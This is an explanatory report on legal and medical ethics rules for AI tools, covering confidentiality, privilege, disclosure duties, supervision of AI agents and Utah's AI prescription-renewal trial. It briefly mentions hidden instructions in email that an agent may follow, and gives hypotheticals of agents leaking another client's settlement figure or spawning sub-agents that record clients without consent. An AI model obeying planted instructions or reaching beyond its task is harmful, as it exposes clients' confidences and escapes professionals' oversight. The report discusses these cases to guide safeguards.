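Model Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers from revealing information relating to a client's case unless the client gives informed consent or an exception applies. The rule covers nearly everything a lawyer learns on the job, including facts that are not secret. It also requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure.

The committee told lawyers to weigh how likely a disclosure is, how sensitive the information is, how hard it would be to add safeguards, and how much those safeguards would interfere with the work. The result depends on the client, the matter, the task and the tool.

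The committee gave lawyers less discretion with self-learning tools, requiring them to get the client's informed consent before entering any information relating to the case. The lawyer has to explain why the tool is worth using, what kinds of information will go into it, how likely later users are to see that information, and how someone could use it against the client. A general sentence in the engagement letter authorizing "the use of AI" is not enough, because clients who sign it on the first day don't know which tool the lawyer will use or what will go into it, and so can't weigh the risk.

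A lawyer doesn't need the client's consent if they enter nothing about the case, for example when asking for the usual defences to a claim for unpaid rent. Removing the client's name may not remove the need for consent. A comment to Rule 1.6 lets lawyers discuss a case as a hypothetical only if the listener is unlikely to work out who or what it concerns. A description such as "the mayor of a small coastal town who is divorcing a dentist" would fail that test.

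### Contracts that bar training

The committee required consent because a self-learning tool's answers could reveal one client's information. That reason doesn't apply to the business versions many vendors now sell under contracts that forbid them to train on customers' inputs. The 2024 conclusion still holds for a chatbot that learns from its users, but for these business versions the lawyer goes back to weighing the ordinary risks, much as with cloud storage.

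The State Bar of California's 2026 guidance takes roughly this approach, requiring informed consent only for tools that "may present material risks to confidentiality or security". Starting in January 2027, however, a new state statute will remove the option of using less secure tools with consent.

Even if a vendor is barred from training its AI on prompts, it may still store them, its staff may be able to read them, a hacker may steal them, or a court may order their disclosure. California's guidance warns that "generalized marketing assurances" are not enough, and that people may accept a product's terms just by using it.

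Judges have started to write similar conditions into protective orders, which control what the parties to a lawsuit may do with each other's confidential documents. Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language* reproduces the most detailed one, from the Colorado federal case *Morgan v. V2X*. Under that order, nobody may enter confidential material into an AI unless a contract bars the provider from training on it and from sharing it with third parties, except where the service cannot run without sharing it. The provider must also let users delete their inputs, according to Damien Charlotin's database of rulings. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a federal court in Kansas barred the use of open AI tools on any evidence the parties exchanged but allowed closed ones. One of its reasons was that nobody can retrieve a document sent by mistake once a model has trained on it.

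### Agents with access to everything

An AI agent can reveal a client's confidential information even if the vendor keeps its promise not to train on the firm's data. Suppose a firm gives an agent access to all its email and files and asks it to draft an update for client A. The agent finds a similar dispute in client B's folder and includes B's settlement figure as a comparison.

The State Bar of California tells lawyers to limit what an agent can access, monitor it, and never let it send client information outside the firm on its own "without appropriate safeguards and human review". The limit on access probably matters most, because an agent that can open only client A's files cannot put a figure from client B's files in an update for A. The lawyer who reviews that update may know nothing about B and would have no reason to question the figure.

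Limiting an agent's access also limits what it can reveal to outsiders. An opponent or a fraudster can hide instructions in an email, and an agent that reads the email may follow them.

### Recording conversations with clients

Video-call software now often records, transcribes and summarizes meetings, sometimes by default. The New York City Bar issued an advisory opinion on such tools, number 2025-6, on 22 December 2025 (Diaz and Forbes, 2026, *Ethical ramifications of using AI in attorney-client conversations*).

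A New York lawyer must tell the client and get consent before an AI records their conversation, according to the summary in Ezel's *NYC-BAR 2025-12-22*. State law lets one party to a call record it without telling the other, but the bar's committee held lawyers to a higher standard based on loyalty and the rule against deception. It rejected the argument that an AI summary is just a form of lawyer's notes. The software makes a voice recording and a transcript before it writes the summary, and people speak differently when they know a verbatim record exists. Illinois's professionalism commission similarly warns on its site 2Civility that lawyers may stop thinking aloud or admitting a case's weaknesses, and that clients may hold back sensitive details.

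Ezel suggests that firms that routinely record can obtain consent in the engagement letter. Because the American Bar Association rejects boilerplate consent, the clause would have to describe the recording and what happens to it. The committee expects lawyers to know where the vendor stores recordings and for how long, whether it trains on them, and whether users can delete them. Keeping every recording may help a firm prove what it advised, but the firm may also have to hand over a careless remark.

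The lawyer has much less control when the client is the one recording. The committee offered three partial remedies. The lawyer can ask the client not to record, or warn them that recording may lose them confidentiality and privilege. The lawyer can also add a term to the retainer agreement that the client's AI record does not settle what the lawyer said unless the client promptly shared it for review.

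Some tools also identify speakers by their voiceprints, which Illinois, Texas and four other states regulate as biometric data. A New York lawyer on a call with a client in Chicago may therefore have to consider Illinois law as well.

### What a doctor may not paste into a chatbot

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers hospitals, health insurers and most doctors. Under its privacy rules, a company that handles identifiable patient information on a doctor's behalf is a "business associate", and the doctor needs a written contract with it before sharing the information. The contract must limit how the company uses the information, require it to protect the data and report breaches, and bind its subcontractors to the same terms. When the contract ends, the company must return or destroy the information if feasible.

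An ambient scribe's vendor can sign the contract the law requires. A consumer chatbot comes without one, so a doctor may not paste in a patient's visit note, referral letter or laboratory report, even after switching off training in the chatbot's settings.

Deleting the patient's name is not enough. The simplest way to make information exempt from the law is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including phone numbers, record numbers, full-face photographs, most places smaller than a state, and dates more exact than the year. The doctor must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient. A doctor could normally ask, "A woman in her forties has had a dry cough for six weeks; what could cause it?", but could not submit a note with an admission date and the name of a local clinic. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very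 small, though few doctors would arrange this for one question.

HIPAA generally lets a doctor share patient information with a contracted vendor for treatment without the patient's consent. The FSMB policy goes further and advises doctors to get consent before using an AI tool in a patient's care, because the patient's data may go into it. It also advises them to explain how the tool uses and shares that data.

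The contract may still allow some training. It can let the vendor remove the identifiers and use the remaining data for its own purposes. HIPAA no longer restricts the data once the identifiers are gone, so a clinic that objects has to look for that clause before signing.

### Can the other side demand the chats?

Confidentiality limits what lawyers may reveal, while privilege limits what a court can force anyone to hand over. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. A separate doctrine protects "work product", the material people prepare for a lawsuit.

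In the best-known ruling, *United States v. Heppner*, the federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read a client's exchanges with an AI. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, had used the consumer version of Claude to work out his defence after learning that he was under investigation, and later gave the results to his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that its privacy policy allowed its developer, Anthropic, to train on the chats and disclose them to third parties, and that Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. If his lawyers had told him to use Claude, Rakoff wrote, it might arguably have counted as their agent, as an outside expert can.

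National Law Review reads the decision as depending on both the consumer terms and the lack of direction from a lawyer, so that changing either fact would change the analysis. This gives the terms too much weight. Rakoff wrote that Claude's not being an attorney "alone disposes" of the claim of privilege, so a better privacy policy would not have saved Heppner's claim.

Civil courts have mostly protected the chats as work product.

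| Case (2026) | Who used the AI | Could the opponent get the material? |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, February | Plaintiff without a lawyer | No |
| *United States v. Heppner*, February | Defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | Yes |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, March | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Only the name of the tool |
| *Tym v. Cerno*, April | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Not if it was preparation for filings or hearings |
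| *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, May | Expert witness | Yes, any prompts that existed |
| *Tate v. Legacy*, June | Party with lawyers | Only pages that were not work product, and a list of the evidence shared with ChatGPT |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, June | Defendant without a lawyer | No |

The judge in *Warner* reasoned that a party loses work-product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way that makes it likely to reach one, and that AI programs are "tools, not persons". Mondaq's *Subpoena for AI Prompts of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied* reports that the *Assini* court, quoting *Morgan*, accepted that chatbots collect data for training but did not think this removed every expectation of privacy.

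*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) calls *Heppner* the "lone outlier" and attributes the difference mostly to its facts. The courts also disagree about the law. Rakoff held that work product has to come from a lawyer or a lawyer's agent, and he expressly rejected an earlier, contrary civil ruling from his own district. The Texas rule applied in *Tate* protects anything prepared "by or for a party".

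These civil rulings do little to protect a client who pastes a lawyer's advice into a chatbot. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* notes that *Warner* did not decide attorney-client privilege. Clients can lose that privilege by sharing the advice with almost any outsider, and Rakoff held that Heppner had waived it for whatever he passed on from his lawyers. Because a client can disclose what the lawyer has kept confidential, it makes sense to warn clients at the start of a case.

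None of the cases in the table concerns a lawyer who enters a client's confidences into a business tool. A British tribunal addressed something close to this in *Munir* in November 2025. It said that uploading client letters to ChatGPT breaches confidentiality and waives privilege because it places them "on the internet in the public domain", whereas closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot avoid these risks. The tribunal was wrong about ChatGPT, since a chat does not become a public web page. The distinction between open and closed tools is still useful if "closed" refers to the contract, because vendors sell the same model under both consumer and business terms.

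### Can a small practice check a vendor?

The American Bar Association's committee expects lawyers to read a tool's terms of use, privacy policy and contract, or to consult someone who has. They may also need a security expert. The documents should show whether the vendor trains on inputs, how long it keeps them, who else receives them, and whether it will give notice of a breach or a subpoena. A lawyer working alone can do this reading, but it might take an afternoon for each product, and the lawyer would have to repeat it when the terms change.

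A small practice can't check whether the vendor keeps its promises. It has no access to the servers, and a vendor is unlikely to rewrite its contract for such a small customer. Large firms can negotiate terms and ask for audit reports, but they too mostly rely on what the vendor tells them.

Price is another obstacle. The judge in *Morgan* acknowledged that the order would rule out "most, if not all, mainstream low-to-no-cost AI" for confidential material, as quoted in Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*. The order affected a man without a lawyer, but legal aid offices and rural clinics face much the same problem. Legal AI Governance's *New York*, an unofficial guide, still warns firms of 5 to 50 lawyers that they are "exposed" if they cannot document how they vetted vendors.

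A bar association or medical society could review the leading products once, publish its findings and update them when the terms change. This would save thousands of small practices from duplicating work by reading the same few contracts. It would need no new rule, because the American Bar Association's committee already lets lawyers rely on an expert who has analysed the terms. Each practice would only have to confirm that it had bought the reviewed version and was using the same settings.

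## Who must be told that AI was used?

In most of the United States, lawyers must tell a client about their use of AI when it affects an important decision or the bill, and must tell a court only where a judge, court rule or statute requires it. California requires a notice on clinical messages that AI writes to patients, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them.

### Clients

Model Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to keep clients reasonably informed and to consult them about how to pursue their goals. Formal Opinion 512, from the American Bar Association's ethics committee, describes the situations in which a lawyer must disclose AI use under this rule, but does not create a general duty to disclose it.

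If a client asks how the lawyer did the work, or whether AI was involved, the lawyer must answer. The lawyer must also disclose AI use if the engagement agreement or the client's written guidelines require it. Large companies often give their law firms such guidelines.

In other situations the lawyer must tell the client about the use of AI without being asked. The lawyer must do so when the AI's output, such as an estimate of how a lawsuit will end, will influence a significant decision in the case, or when the use of AI bears on the basis or reasonableness of the fee. The lawyer must also tell the client before entering the client's information into a self-learning tool, because doing so requires the client's consent.

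Suppose a woman in a divorce is offered $400,000 to settle. Her lawyer's AI tool predicts that a court would award $350,000, and the lawyer advises her to accept. She needs to know where the prediction came from, because she might prefer the opinion of someone who has tried such cases. If the lawyer used the tool only to shorten the covering letter, she probably doesn't need to be told.

For everything in between, the committee told lawyers to consider how important the tool is to the task, how important the task is to the case, and whether knowing about the AI would change the client's confidence in the work. This leaves the decision to the lawyer, who has the most to lose from a frank answer. A client who doesn't suspect that AI was involved won't ask, and the lawyer can easily conclude that the client wouldn't care. The committee suggested explaining the firm's use of AI in the engagement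 agreement, which at least gives the client a reason to ask.

New York's two large bar associations gave different advice in 2024. In April, a task force of the New York State Bar Association advised lawyers who use AI tools in a case to tell the client. In August, the New York City Bar declined to set a uniform rule on disclosure. According to Ezel, the City Bar's Opinion 2024-5 does not suggest disclosing the AI in Microsoft Word's grammar functions, search engines, Westlaw or Lexis.

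The exception for Word is sensible, but the one for Westlaw and Lexis is harder to defend because both now sell tools that write legal analysis. Under the American Bar Association's approach, a lawyer should tell the client that AI was used if that analysis influences a significant decision, such as whether to settle.

A duty to disclose every use would also be hard to follow. The Illinois ARDC, which investigates complaints against the state's lawyers, expects that users may become unable to turn off some AI features in ordinary software. Lawyers could then no longer offer clients a real choice to opt out. The agency encourages lawyers to rely on business-grade safeguards where possible.

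The New York State Bar Association addressed the subject again in its October 2026 guidelines. Guideline 4A covers communication, disclosure and consent, and Guideline 8A covers candour, accuracy and court submissions. The glossary defines "material use", a term that would allow trivial uses to be excluded from a duty to disclose. The commentary has about nine pages on candour to courts and less than one on communication with clients. The guidelines are only advisory, so they do not change a New York lawyer's binding duty to inform clients.

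### Courts before 2026

Individual judges were the first to demand disclosure. In May 2023, as the *Mata* case was making news, federal judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas required lawyers to file a certificate stating either that generative AI had not drafted any part of their filings or that a human had checked whatever it drafted against print reporters or traditional databases.

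A week later Judge Michael Baylson, in Pennsylvania, ordered lawyers to disclose any use of "artificial intelligence" in preparing a filing and to certify that every citation was accurate. The order did not say "generative", so, read literally, it covered search software that lawyers had used for years.

Later orders covered different uses of AI. Judge Vernon Broderick, of the federal court in Manhattan, requires a certification but exempts research, according to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such orders. The firm finds the wording ambiguous because it covers both "preparation" and "drafting" and might include any preparatory step except research. A party who omits the certificate may face sanctions or have the document struck.

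The result was that a lawyer with cases before five judges might need five different statements.

### New York and California

New York's courts chose the opposite policy from California's. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) sets out Part 161 of the court rules, which has applied to civil and criminal cases in all the state's courts since 1 June 2026. Under Part 161, courts should not prohibit lawyers and parties from using AI to prepare papers. Lawyers and parties also should not have to disclose that use when they file, because their duties "already apply to all submissions", whether or not they used AI.

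The rule's broad definition of AI is another reason not to require disclosure. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations toward goals that people set, which could include a spell checker. If New York had required disclosure for every such system, almost every brief in the state would need a notice.

Official descriptions of Part 161 make it sound stricter than its text. The New York State Unified Court System (2026) says in a notice that lawyers who use AI are "required to carefully review the paper" and make sure it contains no fabricated material. Those words come from an appendix containing a model rule that each court may adopt or ignore. Where a judge adopts the rule, anyone who signs a paper prepared with AI also certifies that they have done this review. Elsewhere, the duty to check comes from older rules against false statements and frivolous arguments.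 The main difference is what the signature certifies, since a lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing can be punished in either courtroom.

The notice also confirms that individual judges may still write their own AI rules. Part 161 encourages them to use the model rule, which contains no disclosure duty. But Legal AI Governance reports that many New York judges require disclosure, so a careful lawyer still has to look up each judge's rules. Legal AI Governance also lists a state bill, S2698, that would require disclosure in civil filings. In *AI and the Courts*, published by the New York State Bar Association, Judge Gerald Lebovits describes Part 161 as an attempt at a uniform statewide floor.

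A judge can also ask about AI after a filing. Fox Rothschild's *AI in New York Litigation* notes that the rule, as the courts first proposed it, does not prohibit such questions. It is therefore wise for lawyers to keep a record of their checking, even if they didn't have to disclose their AI use when they filed. The state's courts also recommended keeping a record in an October guide, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026).

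California's statute, by contrast, will require disclosure for every document. The table compares a lawyer who uses AI only to find cases with one who uses it to draft the brief.

| Text | Disclose AI used only for research? | Disclose an AI draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Baylson's order, 2023 | Probably | Yes |
| Judge Broderick's order | No | Yes |
| Northern District of Texas, local rule | Unclear: covers briefs "prepared using" generative AI | Yes, on the first page |
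| New York Part 161 | No, unless the judge's own rules require it | No, unless the judge's own rules require it |
| California Senate Bill 574, from 2027 | Possibly | Yes |

### Patients

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. These messages must include a disclaimer that AI generated them and clear instructions for reaching a human. Messages about appointments, bills and other clerical matters are exempt.

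The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter or email and stay on the screen throughout an online chat or video. In a phone call, the patient must hear it at the start and at the end. The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over doctors who break the law.

None of this applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. For example, if a clinic's software drafts 40 messages explaining blood test results and a nurse reads and reviews them all, the clinic can send them without mentioning AI. Any unreviewed message needs the disclaimer.

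This means a patient who sees the notice knows that no clinician has vouched for the message, and can call the clinic. It also gives the clinic a reason to have someone read the drafts. But the law does not specify how long a review must take, what the reviewer should compare the draft with, or what record to keep. A nurse who clicks "approve" 40 times in four minutes will probably claim the exemption too, and the patients would have no way to tell.

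The exemption also makes patients less likely to catch errors. In the earlier example of the cough, an AI scribe recorded chest pain that the patient hadn't mentioned. Suppose the clinic also sends the patient an AI-written summary of the visit, and the doctor skims it and misses the error. The patient is best placed to catch it, but without being told that AI wrote the summary, has little reason to read what seems to come from the doctor. A sentence asking patients to report anything they didn't say would help even if the doctor had reviewed the summary carefully.

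Texas Senate Bill 1188 requires both review and disclosure when a practitioner uses AI for diagnosis. Since January 2026, House Bill 149 has also required providers to disclose AI used in a patient's treatment no later than the day of the service, except in an emergency. Texas patients therefore learn that AI was used, but not necessarily whether anyone checked it.

### How people react when told

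People tend to trust the same advice less when they learn that AI was involved. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical answers to medical questions. Some were told that the answers came from a doctor, some from an AI, and some from a doctor with AI's help. Readers given either AI label rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow them.

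The result for the mixed label matters most here because that label fits AI messages that a doctor has reviewed. If Assembly Bill 3030 had required a notice on those too, some patients might have ignored sound advice that a doctor had approved. But the participants were reading about hypothetical problems, and patients who know their doctor may react differently.

A survey of actual patients found a smaller effect. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,400 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system to rate replies to patients' questions. Respondents slightly preferred the AI-drafted replies, which were longer. They were a little less satisfied when told that AI wrote a reply than when told a human did, but most were satisfied either way.

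*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on legal advice with 288 members of the public. Participants were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, but not when they did. They weren't paying clients, so the study provides little evidence of how a client would feel on learning that a lawyer had charged for a model's work.

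Across thirteen experiments in *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trusted someone who disclosed using AI less than someone who said nothing. This gives professionals a reason to keep quiet, but doing so is risky, because trust fell further when a third party exposed the use.

For clients, these results seem to be a reason to disclose AI use. If knowing about the AI would make a client less willing to rely on the advice, the information matters to the client, and that is one of the American Bar Association's reasons for disclosing it. Some supporters of secrecy might take the results as an argument against disclosure, since it lowers confidence in work that may be perfectly good.

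### What a notice is worth to a judge

A court has less interest than a client in how a lawyer works. It needs to know whether the filing is accurate, and a notice that AI was used can only help the judge decide which filings to check first.

How much a disclosure notice helps a judge find invented cases depends on how many lawyers use AI. Suppose one in twenty AI-assisted briefs contains an invented case and no other briefs do. If a tenth of briefs involve AI, a random brief has a 0.5% chance of containing one, and a brief with a notice has a 5% chance, so the judge has good reason to start with the briefs that carry notices. If nine tenths of briefs involve AI, the chances are 4.5% and 5%. The judge then learns almost nothing from a notice, and staff who set aside every brief with one would set aside nearly all of them.

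In that second case, a missing notice would be more informative, but only if lawyers disclosed their AI use honestly. The Federal Court of Canada has required a declaration on AI-generated filings since December 2023. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), a lawyer cited invented cases without declaring any AI use, and admitted using AI only after repeated directions from the court. Lawyers who don't check their citations are presumably more likely to overlook a disclosure rule, so the riskiest filings may be the ones without a notice.

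A better argument for disclosure is that a lawyer who has to sign a statement about AI may stop and open the cited cases. But a certificate that the lawyer has read those cases would prompt the same check more directly, and would apply equally to a fake citation that an associate copied from an old brief. Disclosure can also reveal the lawyer's strategy if a court demands details of the prompts, while confirming that the cases exist does not.

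New York's policy is therefore better for courts, provided that judges enforce the duty to check. California's would be more useful if lawyers stated in their notices what the AI did and who verified the result. A judge can hold a lawyer to "AI found these cases, and I have read each one," whereas a general notice such as "AI was used in preparing this document" will soon not distinguish one brief from another.

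## Can a professional supervise an AI that acts on its own?

Most of the duties covered so far assume that a professional sees the AI's output before anyone relies on it, but an AI agent may act without that review. American bar committees have therefore told lawyers to approve an agent's important acts in advance. Utah is running a trial in which doctors may eventually check only a sample of an AI's prescription renewals, after the pharmacy has received them. A professional can supervise an AI under either arrangement, but only advance approval gives them a chance to stop a particular mistake.

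### From human assistants to software

Lawyers have long delegated work to people without a law licence, such as paralegals and investigators. Model Rule 5.3 permits this but requires the lawyers who manage a firm to set up measures that give reasonable assurance that staff will act in line with the lawyers' duties. Any lawyer who directly supervises an assistant must make reasonable efforts to ensure the same. In 2012 the American Bar Association changed "assistants" in the rule's title to "assistance" to make clear that the rule also covered outside services. The change made the rule easier to apply to software.

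In Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024 before AI agents were common, the American Bar Association's ethics committee applied the duty to supervise mainly to people who use AI. Managers must set clear policies on permitted uses, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and staff follow their professional duties when they use the tools. Firms must also train staff and vet outside AI providers much as they would any contractor.

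Florida's bar had already considered whether to treat the software itself as an assistant. *Florida considers guidance for lawyers' use of AI*, published by CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, lists the questions for the state's ethics committee, including whether lawyers must supervise generative AI by "the standard applicable to non-lawyer assistants". The Florida Bar based its answer, Opinion 24-1, partly on its version of Rule 5.3. Because that rule refers to a "person", the committee treated the standards for human assistants as useful guidance for AI and did not call the software an assistant.

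### Where the comparison fails

A junior lawyer who does careless work can lose their licence. A paralegal has no law licence, but an employer can fire them, and a prosecutor can charge them with practising law illegally. These risks give people a reason to stop and ask when they are unsure. Nobody can punish an AI agent, so the lawyer who uses it faces all the professional consequences.

An agent can also work faster than a person can check its work. If a law firm's website agent talks to 60 prospective clients overnight and each transcript takes ten minutes to read, a lawyer would need ten hours to read them all. A human receptionist takes one call at a time, and a supervisor in the next room can overhear some of the calls.

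Timing also causes a legal difficulty. Under Rule 5.3, a lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct if the lawyer ordered or knowingly approved it. A manager or direct supervisor is also responsible if they learn of it while they can still prevent or reduce the harm, and do nothing. Suppose an injured man asks the website agent how long he has to sue, and it answers three years when the limit is two. If nobody reads the transcript, no lawyer learns of the mistake in time, and this part of the rule doesn't apply. The lawyer could still be in breach for having no safeguards or for using a tool incompetently. With an agent, the duty to supervise therefore depends mostly on what the lawyer did before switching it on.

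A receptionist who misremembers the time limit gets it wrong on their own calls, while an agent may repeat the error in every conversation that night. But the firm only has to correct the agent once.

### What the bars let agents do

Four states have addressed agents in some detail. None of their texts is a binding rule.

| Text | What an agent must not do | What the lawyer must do |
|---|---|---|
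| Oregon Opinion 2026-208 | Appear to take on a client, promise services the firm can't deliver, or guarantee a result | Learn how the agent responds to prompts, and monitor it |
| California's 2026 guidance | File papers or communicate with a court on its own; give legal advice without a lawyer's supervision and review | Review and approve its work, with more oversight for more autonomy |
| Alabama Opinion 2026-01 | Give specific legal advice with no lawyer's review and no notice that it isn't a lawyer | Investigate how a tool works and what it gets wrong before using it |
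| Florida's proposed opinion | Take depositions, negotiate claims, or do anything that calls for a lawyer's own judgment | Tell clients when they are communicating with an AI, or when an agent is recording them |

In February 2026, Oregon's state bar issued an opinion on whether an AI agent may handle client intake, the first conversation in which a firm finds out what a prospective client needs. Its answer is "Yes, qualified", according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*. The opinion avoids treating the agent as a person by applying Rule 5.3 to the company that provides it, so the lawyer supervises a contractor rather than a piece of software. A lawyer who only vetted the company would miss a wrong answer the agent gave about a time limit, but the opinion also requires lawyers to monitor the agent's activities.

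California's ethics committee based the duty to supervise AI on competence. The State Bar of California notes in a footnote to its guidance that competence "requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents". This basis is simpler because it doesn't depend on whether software counts as an assistant or who sold it. A junior lawyer must also exercise independent judgment, and must refuse to use an agent in a way that breaks their professional duties, even if a supervisor tells them to.

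Under Alabama's opinion, specific legal advice from a chatbot like the one in the example may amount to practising law without a licence if the chatbot doesn't tell prospective clients that it isn't an attorney and no attorney reviews its answers. The lawyer who deployed it may be responsible, as the National Law Review explains. Because this scenario combines two failings, it does not settle whether a notice alone would be enough. Oregon's bar considers that disclaimers may address some of the risks but not necessarily all, according to NWSidebar. A disclaimer would do little for the injured man if he believed the agent and waited two and a half years.

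The New York State Bar Association's October 2026 guidelines treat agents separately from other software. Guideline 9D covers nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems, and Guideline 9E is titled "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". The association also has a guideline on public-facing AI and unauthorized practice. It makes sense to group systems by whether they have authority to act, because a program that drafts a settlement offer is much easier to supervise than one that can send it.

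Florida's proposal shows how one instruction can turn into several. A lawyer might give an AI agent broad access and tell it to manage the calendar. The agent could then assign other agents to read the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, notify the people invited and draft agendas. As a result, the lawyer may be recording clients without their consent. A bar committee was due to vote on the proposal in the week of 7 December 2026. If the committee approves it, the bar's governors will probably take the final vote in the spring, Robert reports.

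### Which acts need approval

California's guidance makes lawyers who use agents responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings." Taken literally, that is more than anyone could do. An agent that sorts 10,000 documents makes at least 10,000 decisions, and a lawyer who approved each one would have no reason to use the agent.

The guidance makes more sense if lawyers concentrate their supervision on acts that affect someone outside the firm. Its clearest prohibitions concern filing documents, communicating with a court and making statements on the lawyer's behalf. An agent could search, sort and draft overnight, and the lawyer would approve the result before it went to a judge, a client or an opponent. The lawyer would still have to check the sorting, perhaps by sampling, because a document the agent wrongly set aside would not appear in the draft.

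Technical limits control an agent more reliably than instructions do. An agent without the password to the court's filing system can't file anything, however badly it misunderstands its task. Limiting which client files it can open works the same way.

A live conversation is harder to supervise because no one can approve each sentence in advance. That is probably the best reason for Florida's proposed ban on AI conducting depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath. By the time a supervising lawyer notices a bad question, the witness has answered it. Negotiation by email leaves time for approval, so an agent could presumably still draft an offer for the lawyer to consider. An intake conversation is also live, but a firm can give the agent a narrow script, have it pass any legal question to a lawyer, and call people back the next morning. California's statutory ban on delegating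 the practice of law to generative AI will add to the pressure for such limits when it takes effect in January 2027.

### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

Doctronic, a company whose AI answers health questions online, has also processed prescription renewals for people in Utah since January 2026. The law normally reserves this work for licensed professionals, but a 2024 Utah statute lets a state office suspend particular rules for a company for a limited time so the state can find out whether its product is safe. Federal law doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

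The contract is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), but the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests. If a renewal fits clinical guidelines, the patient gets another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise the case goes to a doctor. Medical Economics (2026) reported a fee of $4 per renewal.

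The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. But the original list of drugs includes some risky ones, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat.

Doctors' review decreases in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When |
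|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of cases passed to doctors | Afterwards |

Press accounts differ from the contract. Medical Economics reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would be a much larger test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. If so, doctors would skip about 90% of the decisions the contract requires them to examine.

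The contract lists what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score that the AI must reach before review is relaxed. The state has promised that the AI must first show "consistent safety", but without a preset score, the state and the company can decide whether a result is good enough after seeing it. They don't seem to have rushed, since Doctronic was still in phase one after seven months.

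### The medical board's objection

The state's medical licensing board learned of the trial only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the trial's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without that assessment, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

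State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. This was a fair answer about phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to later phases. The American College of Physicians, a professional society, made that point in a letter opposing renewals that no physician reviews at the time.

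Doctronic's founders replied that "the status quo is the biggest risk", because 125,000 Americans die each year after not taking their medication, as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. But one of the founders, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem, including people who can't afford the drug. On his figures, that is at most 37,500 deaths, and an AI that renews prescriptions could prevent only some of them. The founders are right that delay can also harm patients. For example, someone who runs out of blood thinners while waiting for an appointment may have a stroke.

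### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. A second doctor then reviewed those remaining cases. For 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one doctor thought renewal was appropriate.

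The 97% figure somewhat overstates the AI's performance. The second doctors saw only the cases that the first doctors had questioned, so their opinions could raise the score but never lower it. If the first doctors had questioned cases at random, the second doctors should have approved about 91% of them. They approved about two thirds, so some of the doubts were probably justified.

Both doctors also judged the information that the AI had collected. If the AI had failed to ask a patient on blood thinners about a recent fall, neither doctor would have seen a reason to refuse, so the agreement rate can't reveal this kind of omission. Giving reviewers the patient's existing medical record would help. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make this access a condition of the trial. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's later presentation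 to the medical board, lists improved requirements on health records among the changes to the trial.

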